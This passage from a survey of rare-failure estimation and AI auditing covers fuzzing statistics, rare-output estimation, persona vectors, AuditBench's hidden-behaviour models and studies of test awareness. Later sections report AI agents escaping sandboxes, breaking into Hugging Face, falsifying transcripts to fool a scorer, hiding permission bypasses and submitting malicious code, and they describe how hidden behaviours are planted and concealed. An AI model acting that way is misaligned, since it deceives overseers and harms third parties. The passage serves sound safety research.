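Here N is the number of animals caught so far and n₁ is the number of species caught exactly once. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all.

In fuzzing, each input corresponds to a catch and each branch of the program to a species. Suppose a fuzzer has run a million random inputs without finding a bug, and 50 branches were each reached by only one input. The estimated chance that the next input reaches a new branch is then 50 in a million, or about one in 20,000. Barakat, in *Towards the absence of bugs*, quotes Böhme's conclusion that, when a campaign has exposed no error, this figure is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. The reasoning is that a first bug would also be a discovery, and one kind of discovery can't be more likely than a discovery of any kind.

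In this example the 3/n rule gives a tighter bound of three in a million. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop, because it shows whether the fuzzer is still reaching new parts of the program.

The estimate also assumes that inputs are independent, but a coverage-guided fuzzer makes new inputs from earlier ones. Branches aren't independent either. If one rare input entered a function that nothing else had reached, it could account for all 50 of the branches seen once, and the fuzzer would have made one discovery in a million inputs rather than 50. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) finds that this dependence between branches makes the standard estimate much too high.

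A more serious problem for safety is that a bug can be in code the tests have already run. In the faulty tax program, random incomes would soon run every branch many times and bring the estimate to zero, probably without revealing the bug. The problem is worse for neural networks, since neuron coverage was a poor guide to their failures.

### Searching for rare outputs or extrapolating to them

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether access to a model's internals helps to estimate probabilities far below 1/n. They used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as Python code or Spanish text. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token as the next token.

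To learn the true probabilities, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion random inputs from each source through each model. They then selected tokens that the model produced for between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would usually have missed any given one of these tokens.

The first approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for having searched:

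estimate = average of [p(x) / q(x)] × hit(x), over inputs x drawn from q

Here p(x) is the normal probability of input x, q(x) is its probability during the search, and hit(x) is 1 if the model outputs the token and 0 otherwise. If the search makes an input 10,000 times more likely than normal, a hit on that input counts as only 1/10,000 of a hit. Wu and Hilton used gradients to guide two kinds of search. One adjusts token probabilities at each position separately. The other takes a random walk, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens.

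The second approach extrapolates from activations and never has to find an input that produces the token. The better of two versions records the final activation vector for n ordinary inputs and splits each vector into two parts. Part a lies along a direction that favours the token, and part b is the rest. The method assumes that the two parts are independent and combines every a with every b:

estimate = (number of pairs for which aᵢ + bⱼ produces the token) / n²

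This produces more than four billion artificial vectors from 65,000 real ones. The simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton graded the estimates with a loss that depends on r, the true probability divided by the estimate:

loss = r − ln r − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0, a tenfold overestimate 1.4 and a tenfold underestimate 6.7. The table gives the average loss over the eight sources.

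| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Activations, bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Activations, recombined parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, each position separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The single guess represents ordinary sampling. Both searches beat both kinds of extrapolation at every size, and the recombination method lost much of its advantage over the single guess as the models got deeper. Even with extra samples, the recombination method still did worse than the searches, which suggests that the two parts of the activation vector are not really independent.

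Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because some triggers are practically impossible to find by searching. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but it is easy to estimate how often a random input would. A planted password of several tokens is similarly hard to find.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, question the comparison itself. Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using known true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu use a loss that stays finite and needs no such adjustment. They also add a new activation method that approaches the rare event in stages:

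P(rare event) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K

The method could split a one-in-a-billion event, for example, into nine stages, each with a probability of one in ten. At each stage, it keeps the activation vectors that come closest to producing the token and makes variations of them that still resemble normal activations.

On the same small models, the searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method was the best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized far more, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer looking for catastrophic failures might prefer that bias. The staged method can also reach activation vectors that no text would produce. Nobody knows whether either result holds for a large model.

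### Forecasting from output probabilities

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studied full-sized Claude models without using activations. It starts from the fact that a passed test can provide more information than the pass itself. For example, a model might give a harmful answer to a request for instructions to make chlorine gas once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal, but the probability of a harmful answer can still be measured.

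The method measures this probability for every query in a small evaluation set, takes the ten highest values, and extends their trend to a larger number of queries. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, the trend is

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k come from the fit. Suppose Q is 0.0001 for 100 queries and 0.01 for 1,000. The left side has halved, from 9.2 to 4.6. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, Q will be 0.1 for 10,000 queries and 0.32 for 100,000. The developer would then expect the worst query in a large deployment to succeed about a third of the time, although 1,000 single attempts would probably have produced no harmful answer.

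Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. Their baseline fits a bell curve to all the query scores instead of extrapolating from the most extreme ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Trend in the extremes | Bell curve |
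|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a harmful output for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad ones must have raised the average. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Before a release, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

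Most of the misuse results concern the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17. All the forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries, and an attacker who adapts to the model would break that assumption.

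When harmful answers are rare, estimating their rate by sampling whole answers takes many samples. Jones and colleagues suggested using importance sampling to reduce the number, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, applies it. They steer the model's activations to create an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If 250 of 500 answers are harmful and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimate is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. The method can estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 samples, whereas 500 harmless answers from the original model would show only that the rate is probably below 0.6%, by the 3/n rule. The estimate will be too low if the original model fails in ways that the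 steered version rarely does.

This kind of estimate doesn't require knowledge of a model's internals either. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method for estimating how often prompts from a defined distribution cause severe behaviour, and applies it to ten open models and to commercial models available only through an interface. The researchers found close agreement with direct sampling wherever they ran both, but did not check the method's estimates for much rarer events.

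### Failures that training will introduce

All these methods examine a finished model, but a developer about to train a model further would like to know how the new data will change it.

One way to estimate these failures is to measure a trait as a direction in activation space. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. An automated procedure takes a written description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter, and collects activations from responses that show the trait and responses that don't. The persona vector, v, is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Cencerrado and colleagues used the same calculation for their failure probes.

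To predict how training on a dataset will affect a model, a developer can measure how much further the dataset's responses lie along v than the model's own responses to the same prompts. A large positive difference predicts that training will strengthen the trait. The developer has to name the trait first, so this method won't reveal a change that nobody thought of.

#### An early sign of misalignment

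In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank. Few people would have predicted that training on a narrow kind of bad answer would make a model malicious in general, an effect called emergent misalignment.

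To find the cause, they ran a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o before and after the training and compared the features' average activation on 44 test prompts. They then steered the model with each of 1,000 features whose activation had increased by a large amount. Ten had especially strong effects, and a "toxic persona" feature had the strongest. Adding its direction to the original model caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. Such features' activations were also enough to distinguish the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones, even on a single prompt.

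Wang and colleagues report that the toxic persona feature sometimes predicted misalignment from a training procedure before their behavioural test showed any. That makes it a possible early warning, but a developer would need to know how often it predicts misalignment correctly and how often it rises when no misalignment follows. The behavioural test used only 44 prompts, so a larger one might have detected the problem just as early. The warning also comes only after some training has taken place, whereas a persona vector can be applied to the data beforehand.

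Another concern is that the researchers found the feature by studying models that were already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing their effects with those of random directions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, and steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Both studies strengthen the evidence that such features cause the behaviour, but this does not settle how early or how reliably the features give warning.

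#### Predicting what a dataset will teach

The interpretability company Goodfire makes a bolder claim in its June 2026 announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*. The claim concerns preference data, which pairs each prompt with a chosen response and a rejected one. Training on this data makes the model more likely to give responses like the chosen ones. People may choose a response because it is helpful, but the model can also learn other traits the chosen responses share, such as emojis or flattery.

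Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the full method. They run both responses through the model before training, record the SAE features, and group features that tend to occur together. They also group the response pairs by topic. For each topic and feature group, they calculate

Δ = (average of u within the topic) − (average of u elsewhere)

where u is how much more often the features appear in the chosen response than in the rejected one. A large positive Δ predicts that training will strengthen those features on that topic. A second version groups the data by prompt, to find changes that occur only in response to certain requests.

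Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 pairs. The first version predicted the changes in features with an R² of 0.9, and the version based on prompts reached 0.58. They attribute the lower figure partly to the fact that many of the prompt groups each make up only about 0.1% of the data.

The high R² of 0.9 measures agreement between features in the data and features in the trained model's responses to prompts from the same dataset, not how accurately the method forecasts failure rates. The researchers therefore tested some of the predicted behaviours directly. After training, the model complied with more harmful requests, particularly when the user presented them as fiction. It also gave more web links on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented, and praised users who asked nonsensical physics questions. General tests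 of flattery had shown almost no change, so the analysis found a narrow problem that those tests missed. But the researchers chose striking examples to check and did not report how many predicted behaviours failed to appear, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

Goodfire also cites a test with a planted behaviour. Its researchers added goblins to some of the training responses, and the model began mentioning goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. Goodfire reports that its method identified and removed the problem. But in the experiment that Bhalla and colleagues describe, the researchers built their goblin detector from separate examples of goblin-filled and ordinary text. The experiment is therefore a good test of the repair, but a weaker test of whether the method would find goblins if researchers didn't already know to look for them.

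Repairs were less reliable for the behaviours that nobody had planted. The best intervention reduced each of four such behaviours that depended on the type of prompt, including the physics flattery and the invented links, on average, but only the reduction in links was statistically significant. Goodfire's related *Probe-Based Data Attribution* starts after a harmful behaviour has emerged and uses probes to trace it to training examples. Removing those examples and retraining reduced the behaviour significantly.

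*Anatomy of Post-Training* doesn't compare its main results with those of a method that makes no use of the model's internals. A short script could count how often emojis or links occur in chosen and rejected responses. The physics flattery is a better test, because a group with 0.1% of the data contains about 260 pairs, and someone who read 1,000 pairs at random would expect to see only one of them. A language model could read all 260,000 pairs and list the patterns it found. Goodfire argues that such a reader would have to guess what the trained model will learn, whereas its own method measures the concepts the model uses. Someone could compare the two methods by recording the predictions from each before training and then counting how many came true.

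## Auditing models for hidden behaviours with internal tools

Unlike Goodfire's goblin experiment, an auditing game is a blind test. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and a second team investigates the model without knowing what the behaviour is.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model a reward-hacking objective, the goal of exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers, and then trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the game found the objective. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists extracting a hidden goal among the tasks for which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have been useful. But the number of winning teams doesn't show whether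 any of them would have lost without an SAE.

Investigators do not always succeed. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues ran a game with models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. Investigators could not identify those models with black-box access alone.

Games with human teams are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Bricken and colleagues therefore gave the model from the first game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger set of models for auditing agents to investigate.

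### How AuditBench works

The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant named PRISM-4. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, some versions give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treat everyone else normally. Other versions hardcode the expected test results when a programming problem is impossible, and present the code as a complete solution.

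The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of the models then confessed when asked, which a model with a truly hidden behaviour might not do. The researchers collected these confessions, had another model rewrite them to remove the revealing parts, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. For half the models they used KTO, which also trains the model away from the original confessions. Models trained with KTO confessed less often than those trained with the simpler method. The 56 models cover every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training for concealment.

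Each investigation has three steps:

1. The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, talks to the target model and may also have one additional tool.
2. After the agent has written 25,000 tokens, it must list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.
3. Another model compares the guesses with the true behaviour. The run succeeds if any of the ten is right.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for each model with each tool, or 896 runs per tool. Allowing ten guesses is generous, and is comparable to measuring top-10 accuracy in fault localization. Wrong guesses aren't penalized and every model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

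Some of the tools need no access to the model's internals. Prefilling forces the target to begin its reply with words that the agent chooses. User persona sampling makes the target write the user's next message, and text completion gives it raw text to continue without the chat format. A model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it outside that role. The agent could also read conversations from Petri, an automated tester that had already questioned each target using 106 standard instructions.

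The researchers also built "scaffolded" versions of prefilling, user persona sampling and text completion, in which an auxiliary model writes many varied prompts, runs them on the target and returns the results to the agent.

Five tools use the target model's internals: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, the logit lens and two steering methods. The logit lens applies the model's final step to activations from a middle layer to show which words the model would predict at that point. One steering method pushes the target towards honesty, and the other pushes it towards a state in which it tends to confess.

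### What the agents found

The table gives the share of successful runs across all 56 models.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

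The three best tools were all black-box, and they were useful only with the auxiliary model. Ordinary chat was enough to reveal behaviours such as flattery and self-promotion, which the targets showed in normal replies even though they rarely confessed to them.

White-box tools helped on only one of the four groups of models. The third column below compares the average success of the five white-box tools with that of ordinary chat.

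| How researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confessions | White-box tools compared with chat | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Simpler method | 46.9%, up from 40.2% | 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% |
| Conversations | Simpler method | About the same, near 34% | Modest gain |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points worse | At most 2.1 points above chat |

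With text completion, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall, but the rate was about 85% on models trained on documents and averaged only about 31% on models trained on conversations. Asking a model to continue raw text is a natural way to make it repeat documents it has learned, so much of text completion's success probably comes from how the researchers planted the behaviours. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat.

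Among the white-box tools, activation oracles and steering towards confession did best, each beating ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any group. The gain of 6.7 points on the first group may be slightly overstated, because Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and six of those belong to that group of 14.

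The design also puts white-box tools at a disadvantage. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle read activations from 50 generic prompts, whereas the auxiliary model tailored its prompts to a hint from the agent. A model that sabotages reward functions may show no sign of it until someone asks for a reward function. No configuration read the activations produced by the auxiliary model's prompts.

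None of the tools compared the target with the original Llama model either, although the best entries in the image-classifier competition relied on such comparisons. Minder and colleagues gave an agent the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and the agent identified the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models and their original versions, and report that this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Developers can usually make such comparisons, so these results may be a better guide to what internal analysis can do in practice.

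### Why useful evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues first tested their tools without an agent by checking whether their output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools that passed this check did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

The agents often left good tools unused. They never called plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When they could prefill the target's response, they often used words it would probably have produced anyway. The auxiliary model made up for much of this by doing the work for them.

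A tool can also mislead the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents spent their questions on problems suggested in the summaries, such as self-preservation. With Petri, agents found the model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but they found its concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Steering towards honesty was more harmful, because the steered models often produced false confessions, which the agents then investigated.

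The third cause is that agents struggled to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. On the model that hardcodes test results, the sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for hardcoding. They also misread black-box evidence, mistaking a model's growing enthusiasm over the course of conversations, as described in Petri's summaries, for flattery. Parnin and Orso's students had the same trouble when they clicked on the faulty line without recognising the bug.

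In one case, a feature did lead an agent to the hidden behaviour. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight runs. However, it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools. This model was one of the 12 that the researchers had used to refine the tools.

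No white-box tool helped the agent audit the model that praises only Anthropic researchers. When the agent made the model write user messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. That led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may need less scaffolding. A better agent might also get more from a list of features, so the sparse autoencoder results depend on both the tool and the agent using it. Planted behaviours also may not resemble those that arise by accident.

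### Searching for the kind of request that causes a failure

An auditor who suspects nothing in particular can also search systematically through the requests that ordinary users make. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a black-box method for doing this as a form of red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). They search for a category of prompts, described in plain language, on which a model often breaks a written principle, rather than for a single prompt that makes it do so.

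The search repeats these steps:

1. A language model proposes a category, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles."
2. A second model writes many realistic queries that fit the category.
3. The target model answers them.
4. A scoring model estimates how badly each answer violates a principle, such as "The assistant should not be sexist". Another model checks whether the query openly asked for bad behaviour, so that the search favours surprising failures.
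5. The search combines the scores into one score for the category and uses it to choose what to try next.

Rahn and colleagues trained the first two models on public collections of real queries, so that the categories would resemble normal use. They then compared two ways of choosing the next category. One uses reinforcement learning to adjust the model that proposes categories, so that it proposes more like those that score highly. The other keeps a pool of the queries that produced the worst answers and uses a strong language model to identify what they have in common. This method tests the resulting category, then tries related ones that keep only some of its attributes.

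Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini and three open models, were tested against 12 principles from the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In every setting, both searches found worse categories than random sampling did for the same number of queries. The method based on common attributes usually found them faster, especially when few queries were allowed.

The failures came from harmless requests. One model suggested "Wine and Whine: Advanced Venting Techniques" when asked for funny names for women's academic courses. Another warned of "aggressive migrants" when asked about the disadvantages of Paris. A question about the future of technology was far more likely to produce a prediction that AI would rule humanity when the question was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

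Feature coverage would probably miss that last example because it depends on a combination of language, format and topic. A category also describes the conditions under which a model fails. The Russian replies from Claude Opus 4.6 were a failure of this general kind, so a category search might have found them if someone had thought to include "answer in the user's language" among the principles.

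The method can't find violations of a principle that nobody wrote down, and a search through natural queries is unlikely to include a secret password. The baseline was random sampling, so the results don't show how many of these failures an internal method would have found with the same effort. Like any test that grades outputs, the method relies on the model behaving the same way in the test as it would in use.

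### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

That reliance became a problem when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% on the company's existing tests. Google DeepMind recounts that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that test awareness had partly caused the model's low rates of deception.

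Anthropic's researchers examined how the model's internals changed during training. According to a summary in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", became more active. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that such features also responded strongly to a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail.

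The researchers then tried to suppress the awareness by steering. The simplest version needs only one pair of prompts, one telling the model that it is in a test and the other that it is talking to a real user. If h_test and h_real are the activation vectors for the two prompts, the steered activation is

h′ = h − α(h_test − h_real)

where α sets the strength of the change. With this direction subtracted, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and Google DeepMind gives a misalignment rate of roughly 8%.

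This is one of the clearest cases of access to a model's internals changing the result of a pre-release test. The clean run had revealed little about how the model would behave in real use, because the model could recognise that it was being tested. The 8% rate should not cause too much alarm, though. Transformer notes that misaligned behaviour increased in only some of the cases, and that the steered model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

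The model often wrote that it thought it was being tested, so internal analysis was not essential for raising the suspicion. It was more valuable for measuring what the model would do without that belief. The black-box alternative is to write scenarios so realistic that the model doesn't recognise them as tests, which Google DeepMind considers very difficult, at least in the long term. However, steering the model by subtracting a direction may change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to test awareness, and Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty.

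Sparse autoencoders did not beat the simple direction from one pair of prompts, despite the years of work that researchers had put into them.

### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic has since made this kind of analysis a regular part of its system cards. For Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, Anthropic examined the model's internals in cases where it had covered up wrongdoing. In one case the model hid a way around its permissions, and in another it hid that it had accessed the correct answer to a task. Anthropic also looked for signs that the model was aware of tests, or of the graders used in training, without saying so.

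*Overview*, an outside summary of that system card, describes a behavioural audit of about 2,300 sessions, in which the model improved on almost all of about 30 measures. However, internal analysis found evidence in about 29% of the transcripts that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested. *Section 4a*, from the same summary, adds that the model occasionally reasoned about how a grader would see its work without writing this down.

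Early versions of the model had sometimes taken reckless actions, such as escaping from a restricted environment. Internal analysis showed that representations of positive emotions made the model act more impulsively, while those of negative emotions made it more cautious. Transcripts alone could hardly have revealed this. Anthropic also used the model's internals to monitor training. According to *Section 4b*, an automated system chose SAE features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, then periodically sampled transcripts and flagged some of them.

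Later system cards use a stricter measure, described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with interpretability tools reads each audit transcript, and a judge model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made.

| Model | Audit transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice |
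|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Opus 5 was the most aligned model yet on Anthropic's behavioural audit when it was released. But in almost a third of the audit's transcripts, evidence from the model's internals suggests that it made a choice partly because it thought it was being tested. The audit score therefore reflects a mix of the model's usual behaviour and its behaviour when it suspects a test.

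cheema's main criticism is that these percentages don't show what effect the awareness had. The system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of whether the model would otherwise have behaved better or worse, or by how much. A share of 43% could conceal a serious problem, or it could mean that the model made many small choices differently without changing the outcome. The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 measured the effect directly, so it provides the more useful kind of evidence.

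The percentages are also hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, which nobody can calculate because the model's true state in these transcripts is unknown. Even the best of the ten probes for unspoken test awareness described earlier was unreliable when researchers did know the true state. Anthropic may have better tools, but its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

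### Incidents during cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) examines the evidence available to investigators. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning, and the message board the agents had used to communicate.

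The agents had tried to tamper with this evidence. They believed a scorer would read their transcripts, and METR found that they had researched ways to fake, edit or delete the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small successful falsifications, and METR could not rule out better ones it had missed.

Activations would have been an independent source of evidence, but there is no sign that anyone examined them. Henry reports finding none of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one. METR could not rerun the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. That ruled out activation patching, steering and prompt edits, which all need new runs.

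Henry concludes that the model's internals could have been read but weren't, partly because the tools for reading such long episodes are immature. But OpenAI's account suggests that a simpler method would have been enough to prevent the break-in. The company says its system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier if it had been running. Internal monitoring would be more valuable if agents became better at falsifying what they write.

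*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

These cases complicate the usual concern that a model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. A model may also behave worse if it believes its target is simulated, because it thinks no one can get hurt. A high rate of test awareness in an audit could therefore hide failures or cause them, which is another reason to measure its effect.

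The UK AI Security Institute investigated another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not lower the rate of attacks (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). So a mistaken belief that the target was fake can't be the whole explanation. The institute learned this by changing the prompt, without examining activations.

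Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment only after its models had caused incidents. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 changed the estimate from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the disclosures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is still low for the next model, but argues that such ratings depend more on overall impressions of the data than on any calculation. An internal finding can inform such a rating, but there is no agreed rule for how much it should change the rating.

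### Why two interpretability teams changed direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped aiming for a complete account of how neural networks work. It now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on concrete tasks. One suggested task is to predict which prompt changes will stop an unwanted behaviour. CHIVE later tested activation-reading tools on a very similar task.

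The team gave three main reasons. Models had become capable enough to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when they are being tested. Progress towards complete understanding had been disappointing, both in the team's own work and in other people's. Most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that act in complex environments and reason at length.

Its experience with sparse autoencoders was an important part of this. The team spent much of 2024 on them and at first judged its progress by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. It later decided that it had learned little from these scores about what the tools could do. It then tried practical tasks. The team had predicted that SAE-based probes would generalise better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not, and results on unlearning were similarly poor. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*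 (Nanda, 2025) concludes that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses that researchers had not thought of, but that simple probes and steering vectors work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

AuditBench supports the second half of that lesson better than the first. Nanda recommends sparse autoencoders for tasks like finding an unknown behaviour, yet they gave the agents little benefit. This may be because the agents were worse at interpreting features than an experienced researcher, who might have guessed the meaning of the programming feature that they failed to follow up. Testing this would require human teams to audit the same models with and without the feature lists.

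Some researchers objected to the new direction. One replied to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter answered that most progress comes from many limited improvements. Google DeepMind's team does not rule out that complete understanding could come with more time and investment, but argues that one more researcher will probably achieve more by working on practical problems.

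Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into components. It now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, particularly detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted actions. It also continues some basic research.

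Lindsey emphasises growing demand, whereas Google DeepMind's team emphasised disappointment with earlier methods. The 2026 incidents created a need for investigations that explain why a model acted as it did, and such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time. Lindsey also expects written reasoning to become less informative. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

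In CHIVE, a strong model that read only the text was a hard baseline for internal tools to beat. If models continue to write out less of their reasoning, that baseline will be easier to beat, although the reasoning may also be harder to read with internal tools.

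## Comparing hit rates and false alarms across software and models

Studies of software and of AI models measure success in different ways, so similar percentages can describe very different results. The table lists results from some of the studies covered so far, each with a simpler method for comparison.

| Study and method | What counts as a hit | Answers or inputs allowed | Baseline | Score | Do wrong answers lower the score? |
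|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, all techniques combined | A faulty statement is in the list | 10 statements | 44% (best single technique) | 57% | No |
| Shi and colleagues, FlexFL | The first method named is faulty | 1 method | 47% (combined techniques, slightly different bugs) | 73% | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues, best early tool | A person picks the planted trigger from eight options | 1 choice | 12.5% (guessing) | 49% | Yes |
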